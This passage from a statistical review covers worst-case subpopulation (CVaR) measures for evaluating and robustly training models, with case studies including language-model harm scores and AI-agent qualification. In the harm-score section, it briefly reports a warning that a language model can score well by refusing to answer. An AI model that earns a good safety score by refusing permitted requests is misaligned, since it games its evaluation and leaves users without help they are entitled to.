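When no variables are fixed, the two papers' estimators also have the same large-sample variance, so the choice between them matters only in small samples. Minimising over the threshold again in the held-out fold biases the estimate downward, for the same reason as with the plug-in estimate. Using a threshold from other cases biases it upward, because no threshold gives a total below the true minimum. For the cross-entropy example with 2,000 cases, five folds and μ(Z) known, these biases are about −0.024 and +0.006, both small compared with the standard error of 0.14.

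### The cost of higher orders

Duchi and Namkoong derive the minimax rate for the whole family, the fastest rate at which any method can guarantee that its error shrinks, whatever the loss distribution. Up to logarithmic factors, this rate is n^(−1/2) for orders up to 2 and n^(−1/k) for higher orders k. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes eight times as many cases at order 3, compared with four times as many at orders up to 2.

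The slower rate comes from groups so small that the test may miss them. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on a share 1/n of the population and 0 on everyone else. A test set of n cases has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case every estimate based on the observed losses is the same as for a perfect model. How much this matters depends on how far the measure lets the group grow. The next table gives the true value of the measure for such a model, with levels matched so that each order covers whole subpopulations down to 20%:

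| Test cases n | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 0.098 |
| 16,000 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.0014 | 0.0092 |

At order 1, the error from a missed group is negligible compared with ordinary sampling error. At order 3, the error from a missed group is about 0.1 with 2,000 cases, and halving it takes 16,000 cases.

The rate describes the least favourable population, so estimates from a particular test set may be much more accurate. For the four groups, again with 2,000 cases and levels matched at 20%, the 95% intervals are 0.40 ± 0.030 at order 1, 0.49 ± 0.033 at order 2 and 0.54 ± 0.035 at order 3. The intervals are only slightly wider at the higher orders because the sample contains 40 cases from the worst group. But a standard error computed from the sample cannot account for a group missing from it, so an order-3 interval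 this narrow is trustworthy only if the tester has reason to believe that no group much smaller than the worst one here has a very high loss.

### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

All these methods assume that the test set is a random sample with known outcomes. But a bank knows whether an applicant repays only if it granted the loan, and a hospital may not hear about complications in patients who go elsewhere for later care. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that when outcomes are missing in this way, it may be impossible to rank two models from the data, however many cases there are. Suppose that only 25% of cases have a recorded outcome, half of them positive. One model always predicts a negative outcome and the other always a positive one, so both are wrong on half of the recorded cases. If all the hidden outcomes are negative, the CVaR of the errors at α = 0.50 is 0.25 for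 the first model and 1 for the second, and if they are all positive, these values are reversed.

To get a useful answer, the tester has to limit how much the hidden cases can differ from the recorded ones. Among cases with the same features, the odds of a positive outcome may differ between the two groups by at most a factor of Γ. If half of the recorded outcomes are positive and Γ = 2, the share of positive outcomes among the hidden cases lies between one third and two thirds. If Γ = 1, the odds are the same in both groups.

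For a binary outcome, the model's prediction determines the two possible losses of each hidden case. CVaR is highest when the outcome with the larger loss has its highest allowed probability in every hidden case, and lowest when that outcome has its lowest allowed probability. The minimum formula gives both values. The calculation is simple because the same outcome has the larger loss at every threshold. Every CVaR between the two values is also compatible with the data.

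More data of the same kind doesn't shrink this range. In simulations with Γ = 2 and α = 0.25, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average width of the confidence interval from 0.614 to 0.147, but the range that would remain with unlimited data stayed at 0.095.

Mansouri also tested the method on 2012 data from LendingClub, an online lender, with 390,644 applications and known repayment outcomes for 53,367 loans. At α = 0.05, a model that gave defaults extra weight in training had the lowest CVaR on the loans that were made. When CVaR was estimated for all applicants, two of the three pairwise rankings among the models reversed, even with Γ = 1. The estimates for all applicants are speculative because nearly half of the applications had credit scores below 660 and none of those led to a loan, so their losses had to be extrapolated.

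A more reliable check used only the loans with known outcomes. In each of 20 trials, it hid the outcomes of about 55% of these loans in a way that corresponded to Γ = 3, then compared three models. With the correct Γ and α = 0.05, the ranges separated 37 of the 60 pairs of models, all in the right order, and left 23 undecided. With Γ = 1, the method ranked all 120 pairs across two levels of α and got 16 wrong. The correct Γ was known only because the experiment had set it. In practice, it has to come from knowledge of why outcomes are missing.

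If the tester can recover some of the hidden outcomes, the best ones to check first are those with a large difference in excess loss between the possible outcomes and a wide range of possible probabilities, relative to the cost of checking. A hidden outcome adds no uncertainty at a given threshold if the excess loss is the same either way. In the loan experiment, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty at a fixed threshold, compared with 16% for a random choice.

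### Privacy

Publishing a tail measure can reveal information about individuals, because a few people with high losses determine its value. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that replacing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the largest effect one record can have on the measure.

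For a plain average of losses between 0 and B, that effect is B/n. For CVaR it is B/(αn), as Mansouri shows, because each case in the tail can have a weight of 1/α. The total error is therefore of order

$$B\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\alpha n}\right),$$

and for ε up to 1 no private method can guarantee a better rate. With 2,000 cases, losses between 0 and 1 and α = 0.05, the average size of the noise is 0.01 for ε = 1 and 0.10 for ε = 0.1. The standard error in the four-group example was 0.031, so strong privacy can cost more accuracy than sampling does. The formula applies to the CVaR of individual losses with a known upper limit. Cross-entropy has no such limit, so a tester would first have to cap it, and estimating μ(Z) would require a separate privacy analysis of the regression.

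### Heavy tails and corrupted cases

The standard errors above also require the losses to have a finite variance. Mulumudi and colleagues study losses for which only the moment of order 1 + λ is finite, with λ between 0 and 1. They prove that the error of the plug-in CVaR is then of order n^(−λ/(1 + λ))/α, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate. When λ = 1, the variance is finite and the rate is the usual n^(−1/2). When λ = 0.5, the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many cases, as it does for the order-3 measure. If nearby cases in a sequence are related, as in repeated measurements over time, the rate worsens by a logarithmic factor.

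Corrupted cases are a particular problem for CVaR because a wrong label often produces a high loss, which puts the case in the tail. Mulumudi and colleagues propose an estimator that caps very large losses, divides the data into blocks, and uses the median of the block averages in the minimum formula. A few corrupted cases can distort only a few block averages, which have little effect on the median.

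The same property can hide real failures. If a model fails on 0.1% of the population, a test set of 2,000 contains about two such cases. With 20 blocks, at least 18 would usually contain no such case, so the median would hardly reflect the failure. A tester cannot tell from the losses alone whether a case is mislabelled or belongs to a small group that the model serves badly. When αn is small, the tester can check the labels of the worst cases by hand, which avoids having to choose between counting mislabelled cases as failures and missing real failures.

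## Summarising and comparing models under distribution shift

A tester can report the worst-case subpopulation loss at one level α, report it at every level, or set a limit on the loss and report the smallest α that meets it. For the four-group model, the first report would be a loss of 0.40 at α = 20%, the second would be a curve that rises from 0.17 to 1.00 as α falls from 100% to 2%, and the third would be α = 13% for a loss limit of 0.5.

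### One value, a curve or a threshold share

Reporting CVaR at a single level is suitable when a requirement was set before the test, such as acceptable performance for every group that makes up at least 20% of the population. Otherwise, a developer could pick the level that makes the model look best.

The curve removes that choice. It also shows how concentrated the losses are, because α times the CVaR is the part of the average loss that comes from the worst fraction α of the population. At α = 0.20 that part is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, so the worst fifth of the population accounts for almost half of the average loss of 0.17.

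The threshold share α* starts from the highest acceptable loss. Li and colleagues define it as

$$\alpha^*=\inf\{\alpha:\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu(Z))\le\text{limit}\}.$$

Between 10% and 30%, the CVaR of the four groups is 0.2 + 0.04/α. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives α* = 0.04/0.3, or about 13%. Other limits give:

| Highest acceptable loss | Threshold share α* |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 35% |
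| 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 0% |

A smaller α* is better because every group larger than α* meets the limit. If the limit is below the average loss, no share of the population meets it. If the limit is at least as high as the highest loss, every share does, and α* is 0. A group smaller than α* may still meet the limit. Group C, for example, makes up only 8% of the population, and its mean loss of 0.5 is exactly at the limit. Just below 13%, the worst possible combination of cases exceeds the limit. Here that combination consists of groups D and C and about a sixth of group B.

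Sampling error in the curve carries over to the threshold share α*. With 2,000 cases whose losses equal their group means, the 95% interval for α* at a limit of 0.5 is about 13% ± 2 percentage points. Errors in the regression that predicts μ(Z) also affect α*, because Li and colleagues search for it on the uncorrected curve. If the regression predicts 0.7 for group D instead of 1.0, the search gives 11%, which makes the model look safer than it is. A tester can avoid most of this error by applying the correction at each level before finding where the curve crosses the limit.

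### When two models' curves cross

Suppose another model has mean losses of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60 on the same four groups. It is slightly worse on group A and much better on groups C and D.

| α | Original model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 78% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The curves cross at a subpopulation share of 78%. The original model has the lower average loss, but the rival has the lower worst-case loss at every share below 78%. For a loss limit of 0.5, the threshold share is 13% for the original model and 3% for the rival.

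The choice between the models depends partly on how the population is expected to change. The rival's loss is 0.2 lower on each case in group C and 0.4 lower on each case in D, but 0.05 higher on each case in A. Its average loss is therefore lower once groups C and D become about 1.4 times as common at the expense of A. A developer who expects a smaller change has to decide whether a large reduction in loss for 10% of people justifies a small increase for 70%, which the curves can't determine.

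Comparing curves can also mislead, because two models with identical curves can have different worst subpopulations. A hospital that plans to replace one model with the other can instead compute the CVaR of the difference in loss, which bounds how much worse the new model could be for any group of a given size. At α = 0.20, switching from the original model to the rival raises the loss of a group of that size by at most 0.05, while switching back could raise it by 0.12.

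If two models' CVaR curves do not cross, the choice of level and order does not affect their ranking. By Kusuoka's theorem, a model whose CVaR is no higher than another's at every level also has no higher value on any coherent, law-invariant risk measure, including higher-order CVaR.

### Four models for Warfarin dosing

The consortium behind the Warfarin data had found that a linear model predicted doses more accurately on average than several more complex models. Li and colleagues tested whether the linear model is also accurate on small subpopulations. They compared linear regression, ridge regression (a linear method that shrinks the coefficients), random forests and boosted decision trees on the 4,788 patients. Their core attributes were all the available features, including demographics, genetic markers, medication history and existing conditions. They call this choice extra conservative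 and justify it by the need to dose every patient correctly.

The four curves almost coincide, even at α = 5%, which supports using the linear model, the simplest of the four. But for all four models, the loss on the worst 5% of patients is up to six times the average. At that ratio, those patients account for about 30% of the total squared error.

If prediction errors were normally distributed with the same variance for every patient, the worst 5% of individual squared errors would average 5.6 times the overall mean by chance alone. The CVaR of μ(Z) would still equal the mean, because every patient would have the same expected error. So the sixfold ratio is evidence that the models serve some patients worse only to the extent that the regression separated expected error from chance, which is hard with so many attributes and only about 240 patients in the worst 5%. Some patients' doses may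 also be inherently harder to predict, which would explain why four different models have the same loss on the worst 5%.

The error bars on the curves cover 50 repetitions with different random seeds. They show how much the result depends on the random steps of the procedure, but not how much it would change with another sample of patients. The study also had no data from later patients to check the curves against.

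### Satellite images from later years

The satellite study did have later data. Li and colleagues trained networks on 76,863 images from the years up to 2013, computed the curves on 11,483 other images from the same years, and then tested the networks on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the four networks started from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

- DenseNet ERM, which minimises the average training loss
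- DenseNet IRM, which adds a penalty when the best classifier differs between parts of the data
- DPN-68, which has a different architecture

The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, combines the weights of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, with those of a version of CLIP adapted to the new task. The CLIP WiSE-FT model used here was chosen to have accuracy on past images comparable to that of the other three.

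With all the image metadata as core attributes, such as location and cloud cover, CLIP WiSE-FT had a much lower worst-case loss than the other networks, and its lead grew as α fell. The average loss on past images favoured DenseNet IRM. The later images gave these results:

| Model | Past accuracy | Past loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy, Africa | Later loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
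| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

CLIP WiSE-FT had the highest accuracy and the lowest loss on later images, both overall and in Africa, the region where all four models did worst. Choosing it over DenseNet IRM would have lowered the later loss by 3% overall and by 31% in Africa. Using the tail curve therefore led to the better choice, with most of the benefit in Africa.

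Four models and one shift are still weak evidence, since a random ranking would have put the eventual winner, CLIP, first one time in four. CLIP was also trained on much more data than the other three models, and Li and colleagues included it because earlier work had found it robust. The study therefore can't separate the tail curve's predictive value from CLIP's known advantages. A stronger test would measure how well the tail ranking predicts the ranking under several later shifts, using many models with similar average losses.

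The gap in loss also partly reflects overconfidence. A model that gave equal probability to all 62 classes would have a cross-entropy of ln 62, or 4.13. All three ImageNet-based networks had a higher loss than that in Africa, although they classified almost a third of the images correctly. They must have given the correct class very low probability in many of their errors. Adjusting the probabilities might remove part of CLIP's lead without helping any model recognise more images. CLIP's lead in accuracy in Africa is only 5 to 7 percentage points.

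The results also depend on which attributes are treated as core. Adding the true class to the metadata made the worst-case losses considerably higher for all the networks, since some kinds of land use are much harder to recognise than others. In another version of the analysis, the year is a core attribute, and the bound does not formally cover the later images because the older data contain none from those years. The study shows that the curve helped to pick a model, but the later losses do not test the bound.

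### Sepsis models and the patients behind the tail

In the sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues also used the worst-case curve to compare an ordinary model with one they had trained to be stable when doctors change how they order laboratory tests. Both were random forests with 17 features, trained on data from the same hospital. The stable model's lead grew as the worst subpopulation shrank, and it was statistically significant for subpopulations of 10% or less.

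The paper also compares the ordinary model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score for detecting deteriorating patients. On the model's worst subpopulation of each size, the model was still significantly more accurate than qSOFA. This is a demanding test because the procedure selected patients on whom the model does badly, without regard to how qSOFA does on them. From this result and the small loss of accuracy when the ordering rate doubles, the paper concludes that the model is safe to use under a wide range of testing policies.

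That conclusion relies heavily on accuracy, which is a poor measure for a rare disease. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a rule that never diagnosed it would be about 97.9% accurate. Because the method holds disease status fixed, that rule would have the same accuracy in every subpopulation and so appear stable. The 10,000 test patients would also include only about 210 with sepsis, and the worst 10% only about 21. A loss that counts a missed case of sepsis more heavily than a false alarm would address the problem with accuracy, but would make the estimate depend even more on those few patients.

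Most searches for underperforming patient groups start from groups that someone has named. Subbaswamy and colleagues work in the other direction: they find the worst subpopulation and then examine who is in it. This can reveal a group that nobody thought of, but describing the subpopulation one attribute at a time can point to the wrong patients. In the four-group example, the worst 5% consists of group D (younger patients at the second clinic) and part of group C (older patients at the first):

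| Attribute | Share of the population | Share of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 28% | 60% |
| Second clinic | 22% | 40% |

The older patients at the second clinic (group B) have a mean loss of only 0.2, and none of them are in the worst 5%. An auditor might still suspect them of having high losses, because each attribute is about twice as common in the worst 5% as in the population.

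A decision tree that predicts membership from age and clinic together would find the right groups and give a rule that a doctor can apply, such as "under 60 and at the second clinic". The tester then has to measure the model's loss on fresh cases that fit the rule, because a search over many rules tends to find some that look bad by chance. The group the rule selects usually has a lower loss than the worst subpopulation, since a short rule also includes some patients whom the model serves well.

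### Harm scores for language models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied CVaR to the answers of eleven language models released in 2024 and 2025. They gave every model the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models acted as judges. Without knowing which model had written an answer, they scored it for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Each combined score h lies between 0 and 1. The loss for a prompt is approximately

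$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i),$$

which grows quickly when any score nears 1 or when several are high together. The main result for each model is the CVaR of L at α = 0.05, the average over its worst 45 or so prompts.

The values range from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. The paper's abstract states that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its table of overall results does not support this. Every pair of models whose CVaRs differ by more than a factor of two also has average losses that differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The two rankings are the same except for one pair of neighbours:

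| Model | Average loss | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |

A developer choosing among these eleven models would learn little from the tail beyond what the average already shows. Their average harm differs so much that it decides most comparisons. The tail would matter more in a choice between models with nearly equal averages.

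The scale of the loss is another difficulty. Abhishek and colleagues describe the scores as meaningful in their order but not as calibrated probabilities of harm. An average of scores, however, depends on the distances between them. The paper also computes CVaR for the combined harm score before the logarithm. Both scores put prompts in practically the same order, but they rank two of the models differently:

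| Model | CVaR of the logarithmic loss | CVaR of the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.895 | 0.967 |

Both gaps are tiny, and the paper recommends sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them strictly. When the prompts were repeatedly resampled, the CVaRs of 80% of the pairs were statistically distinguishable.

The judges also affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest score, was one of the three judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both a judge and one of the models tested. The paper reports that the relative order of tail risk is stable when judges are removed, but it does not compare the scores with human ratings. It also warns that a model can score well by refusing to answer.

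Abhishek and colleagues, Li and colleagues in their two applied studies, and Subbaswamy and colleagues in the sepsis study all report only order 1. A higher order would widen the gap between some models. For example, at a smallest subpopulation share of 20%, the gap between the original four-group model and its rival is 0.12 at order 1 and 0.17 at order 2. But a higher order would not suit the harm scores, because only their ranking is reliable.

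### Whether anyone meets the worst 5% of prompts

The subpopulation interpretation of CVaR assumes that the test cases represent a population. Benchmark designers choose prompts to probe particular problems, so 5% of the prompts need not correspond to 5% of any group's requests. CVaR also changes with the benchmark's composition. If someone doubled the benchmark by adding 901 harmless prompts to which every model responds safely, the worst 5% of the longer list would be the worst 10% of the original. The same change in the four-group example lowers the CVaR at 5% from 0.70 to 0.60, although the model is no safer.

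Each model also has its own worst 45 prompts, so CVaRs of 3.8 for one model and 5.7 for another may be averages over quite different prompts. The prompts in either set may have nothing in common except that the model did badly on them, and no single user would necessarily send them all.

The high losses in the tail are also partly due to chance, because the study used one answer to each prompt. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer, with a loss of 1, in 5% of attempts at every prompt. The CVaR at 5% in a single run is then close to 1, although the expected loss on each prompt is 0.05. To separate chance from real differences between prompts, a tester can collect several answers to each prompt, use some to select the worst prompts, and measure the harm in the remaining answers to those prompts.

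The worst prompts do matter when users seek them out. Someone trying to get abusive text from a model might try many requests and keep the ones that work. But that person can also write prompts outside the benchmark and send the same one a thousand times, so a limit of 20 times the original frequency does not describe their behaviour. A better estimate for ordinary users would take prompts that users have sent and define subpopulations by features those users share, such as language, topic or profession. A 5% share would then refer to a real part of the model's actual use.

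### Qualifying agents with limited tail data

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a company can rely on an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The procedure evaluates the agent together with a rule for sending some of its work to human reviewers. It looks for the cheapest rule that meets a target success rate, then tests that rule on cases not used to choose it. A company may add a limit on CVaR if some failures are much more serious than others.

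The main case study uses only the success rate. Sixteen systems answered 750 questions about patient records, with half the questions used to choose the review rule and half for the final test. On the first half, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors. These results assume that human reviewers get 90% of their cases right.

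CVaR would have added nothing to this study as it stands. With a 0–1 loss, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 1 for any system that fails on at least 5% of cases, and under the assumption about reviewers, every failure rate is at least 10%. To set a useful limit on CVaR, the company would have to grade failures by their consequences, for instance by giving a missed kidney injury a higher loss than an incomplete citation.

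A rule qualifies only if the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval reaches the target. For example, GLM-5.2 had an estimated success rate of 76.2%, just above the target, but did not qualify because the lower bound was 72.5%. Chatrath and colleagues classify a rule that fails this test as not qualified or as lacking sufficient evidence, and do not allow anyone to adjust it on the same cases. They also report the accuracy human reviewers would need for each rule to qualify, which is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 80% for GPT-5.4. Like α*, this figure turns an uncertain assumption into a threshold that a user can check.

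A similar test for CVaR needs an upper confidence bound, and distribution-free bounds provide one without assuming any particular shape for the losses. A simple version starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 95% confidence, the true share of cases above any given loss exceeds the share in the sample by at most

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

at all losses at once. The least favourable population that fits this statement has an extra share ε of cases at the highest possible loss B. If ε is below α, the CVaR is therefore at most

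$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}B+\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}(\ell),$$

where the hat marks the value in the sample. For 2,000 cases from the four groups and B = 1, the bound is 0.51 at α = 0.20 and 0.97 at α = 0.05, compared with estimates of 0.40 and 0.70. Since the bound covers every level, it also applies to the threshold share. For a limit of 0.5, α* is at most 21% with 95% confidence, compared with an estimate of 13%.

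The final test in the agent study had 375 cases, which makes ε about 6.3%. Because this exceeds 5%, the bound at α = 0.05 is the highest possible loss, however well the agent did. More refined methods give tighter bounds in the tail, but none can rule out a group that the test could plausibly have missed. A group that makes up 0.8% of the population has a 5% chance of being absent from 375 cases. Such a group could make up 16% of the worst 5%, so a distribution-free bound has to allow for the highest possible loss on at least that 16%. If an agent's rare failures could be very damaging, a company needs either many more cases or a deliberate search for the situations that cause them.

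### When the losses within groups change

All these reports describe the test population. To turn them into a guarantee about a new population, a user has to assume that the expected loss given the core attributes stays fixed. A user who has new data with known outcomes can check this directly by reweighting the old group losses to match the new mix of groups and comparing the result with the model's actual loss on the new data.

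Suppose a hospital with the shifted mix described earlier, where group C is twice as common and D four times, uses the four-group model. If the losses within each group stayed the same, the average loss would be 0.256. If the observed average is 0.35, the change in mix explains 0.086 of the increase from 0.17, and changes within the groups explain the other 0.094. The CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0.36, so the observed loss is still below the bound even though the assumption behind the bound is false.

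The two-hospital sepsis result is ambiguous in the same way. The worst-case estimate would normally be lower than the actual accuracy, because few real shifts select exactly the worst patients. The close match at the second hospital could mean that the change in testing was nearly the worst possible, or that something else also changed. In the satellite study, comparing the later African images with earlier African images of similar places and land uses would help separate a change in mix from a change in difficulty. The published averages do not allow this comparison, because the past figures combine all regions.

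Changes within groups can also reverse a ranking of models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested image classifiers on three benchmarks in which the smallest group is usually the hardest. It measured accuracy on the worst group before and after changing the kind of images within the minority group. A training method called PDE was slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, but its performance fell by about 34.7% after the change. Comparing the methods by the worst group's loss on the original data would therefore have favoured the more fragile one.

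The same experiments show how wrong labels can distort a comparison. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs, two methods appeared to do better on their worst group after the shift than before it, because the original data labelled three species of land birds as waterbirds. With the labels corrected, both methods did worse under the shift, as one would expect. Errors in only three species could have this effect because those birds counted towards the worst group's result, which a small number of cases can change greatly.

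The researchers designed the shifts in these experiments, so the results show that changes within groups can make a worst-group comparison misleading, but not how often this happens in practice. A user can check this for a particular application by keeping labelled data from successive years or sites and repeating the comparison of predicted and observed losses. If the reweighted losses have been close to the observed losses after past changes, the worst-case curve is a reasonable guide to the next change. If not, the user needs to add the missing variables to the core attributes or collect labelled cases from the new population before relying on the model there.

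## Training models to minimise these measures

A developer who finds that a model has a high worst-case loss may want to retrain it to minimise that loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training cases. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the highest average loss over an uncertainty set, so the objective becomes CVaR or a higher-order version of it. This has helped in some experiments but not in others.

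### The objective and its gradient

Write θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(θ) for its loss on a case. The minimum formula for CVaR turns training into a joint minimisation over the model and the threshold:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta)-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

If the loss is convex in θ, as cross-entropy is for a linear model, the expression is convex in θ and η together. Gradient descent can then adjust both without getting stuck in a poor local minimum. The gradient for θ gives a weight of 1/α to each case with a loss above the threshold and zero to those below it.

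At any order, the gradient of the measure is the average gradient of the loss over the current worst-case population, provided that this population is unique. In the four-group example, a higher order therefore gives group D more influence on training. If the loss on group D falls below the loss on group C during training, group C then receives the largest weights in the worst-case population.

Uneven weights also make the training data less informative. With weights L, n cases carry about as much information as n/E[L²] equally weighted ones. For the four groups with a smallest subpopulation share of 20%, 10,000 training cases are equivalent to about 2,700 equally weighted ones at order 1 and 2,000 at order 2.

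### Why small batches bias the gradient

Most training programs compute each gradient from a small random batch of cases. This batch gradient is correct on average when the objective is the average loss, but biased when it is CVaR. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the bias to each batch having its own best threshold, which also makes the plug-in estimate too low.

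The bias shifts weight towards groups that the model already serves well. At α = 0.10, the worst tenth of the population consists of groups C and D. In a batch of 10, the worst tenth is a single case, which may come from neither group. The average shares of the gradient's weight are:

| Group | Mean loss | Whole population | Batches of 100 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
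| B | 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 32% |
| C | 0.5 | 80% | 68% | 47% |
| D | 1.0 | 20% | 20% | 18% |

For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove that the bias in the CVaR of a batch of n cases is at most of order B/√(αn). They also trained linear classifiers on features that pretrained neural networks extracted from images of digits and from ImageNet. In most of these experiments, batches of more than 10 cases gave little bias. Training with gradients computed from the full training set took 9 to 16 times as much computation as training with batches of 50 to 5,000 cases on the digits, and 27 to 36 times as much on ImageNet.

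One method avoids the bias by keeping η as a separate parameter and updating it gradually, since the batch gradient is correct on average for any fixed η. However, the upper bound on the computation needed grows like 1/α² instead of 1/α. Another method corrects the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch. Its theoretical guarantee is close to the best possible, but in the experiments its noisier gradients made it slower than ordinary batches.

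Higher-order measures take a root of an average, and the root of a batch average is biased even when the threshold is fixed. For order 2, replacing the limit on the size of the shift with a penalty proportional to its chi-squared divergence makes the bias shrink like 1/n. Levy and colleagues suggest tuning the size of the penalty on validation data, since users rarely know the right limit in advance.

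### Early gains on digits, crime rates and dog breeds

Duchi and Namkoong, in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested robust training on a hidden minority of images. They replaced up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten digits with typewritten ones and did not tell the classifier which were which. They used order 2 with a radius that covers whole subpopulations down to about 1%. The error rates on new typewritten digits were:

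| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, ordinary | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ordinary | Digit 9, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The error rate on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. Robust training therefore helped the typewritten minority with little loss of accuracy on the handwritten majority, but extra data helped more. Adding 540 typewritten images, which raised their share from 0.1% to 1%, halved the error rate of ordinary training on typewritten digits, while robust training at 0.1% reduced it by only a seventh. With no typewritten images in the training data, robust training raised the error rate on the digit 6 from 35.6% to 38.4%.

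Duchi and Namkoong also predicted violent crime rates from 122 attributes of each community. Over 50 random splits of the data, robust training gave much smaller losses in the tail than three standard forms of regularisation, with a similar or slightly higher median loss. In a third experiment, a classifier had to recognise 120 breeds of dog, and a prediction counted as correct if the true breed was among its top five. Robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%, and overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. A method that gives up average performance to protect the tail should not raise the average, so Duchi and Namkoong suspect that robust training acted partly as regularisation.

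On ImageNet, Levy and colleagues found that the loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5–10% and accuracy on them rose by about 4 percentage points, but the average loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

Robust training can lower the tail loss when a single model has to compromise between groups, but not when the model can already fit every group as well as possible. Duchi and Namkoong show this for linear regression. When the linear model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimise the average squared error and all of the robust objectives. A high tail loss then comes from the noise, and retraining cannot lower it.

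### A minority whose members leave

Training for the average can also make a small group smaller. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a service that retrains its model on data from its current users. If group g has λ users and an expected loss R, the number in the next round is

$$\lambda_g^{\text{next}}=\lambda_g\,\nu(R_g)+b_g,$$

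where ν(R) is the share who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of new arrivals.

In one of their examples, the model predicts a single number θ for everyone. The right answer is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. In each round, a group with average loss R keeps a share e^(−R) of its users, and both groups receive the same number of new users. When the groups are equal in size, ordinary training chooses θ = 0, and each group has a loss of 1. If one group reaches 51% of users, θ moves to 0.02. That group's loss falls to 0.96 and the other's rises to 1.04, so a larger share of the smaller group leaves. Each round multiplies a small imbalance by 3/e, or about 1.10. Eventually the model's predictions are almost perfect for the larger group and hardly any of its members leave, while the smaller group consists mostly of new arrivals.

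Minimising CVaR at any α up to the smaller group's share keeps θ at 0, because CVaR is then the higher of the two losses. Both groups keep the same fraction of their users, and each round shrinks the imbalance to about 37% (1/e) of its previous size. The training does not require group labels.

Hashimoto and colleagues use order 2 instead, with a chi-squared ball of radius (1/a − 1)², where a is the smallest group's share. This protects every group, but a radius of 1/a − 1 is enough to protect a whole subpopulation of share a. For a = 20%, their radius is 16 instead of 4, and the ball covers whole subpopulations down to about 6%, so training would concentrate on much smaller groups than intended. For the four groups, the objective would be 0.77 instead of 0.49. In their experiment with crowd workers using a text autocomplete system, robust training raised satisfaction among minority users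 and slowed the growth of the gap between groups.

### Outliers in the tail

Robust training gives the most weight to cases with high losses, and some of those have wrong labels. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters in *DORO*, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases in three ways, minimising the average loss, CVaR or a chi-squared objective. Both robust methods had lower accuracy than ordinary training, on average and on the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The robust losses fell steadily, which suggests that the problem was the objective rather than the optimisation.

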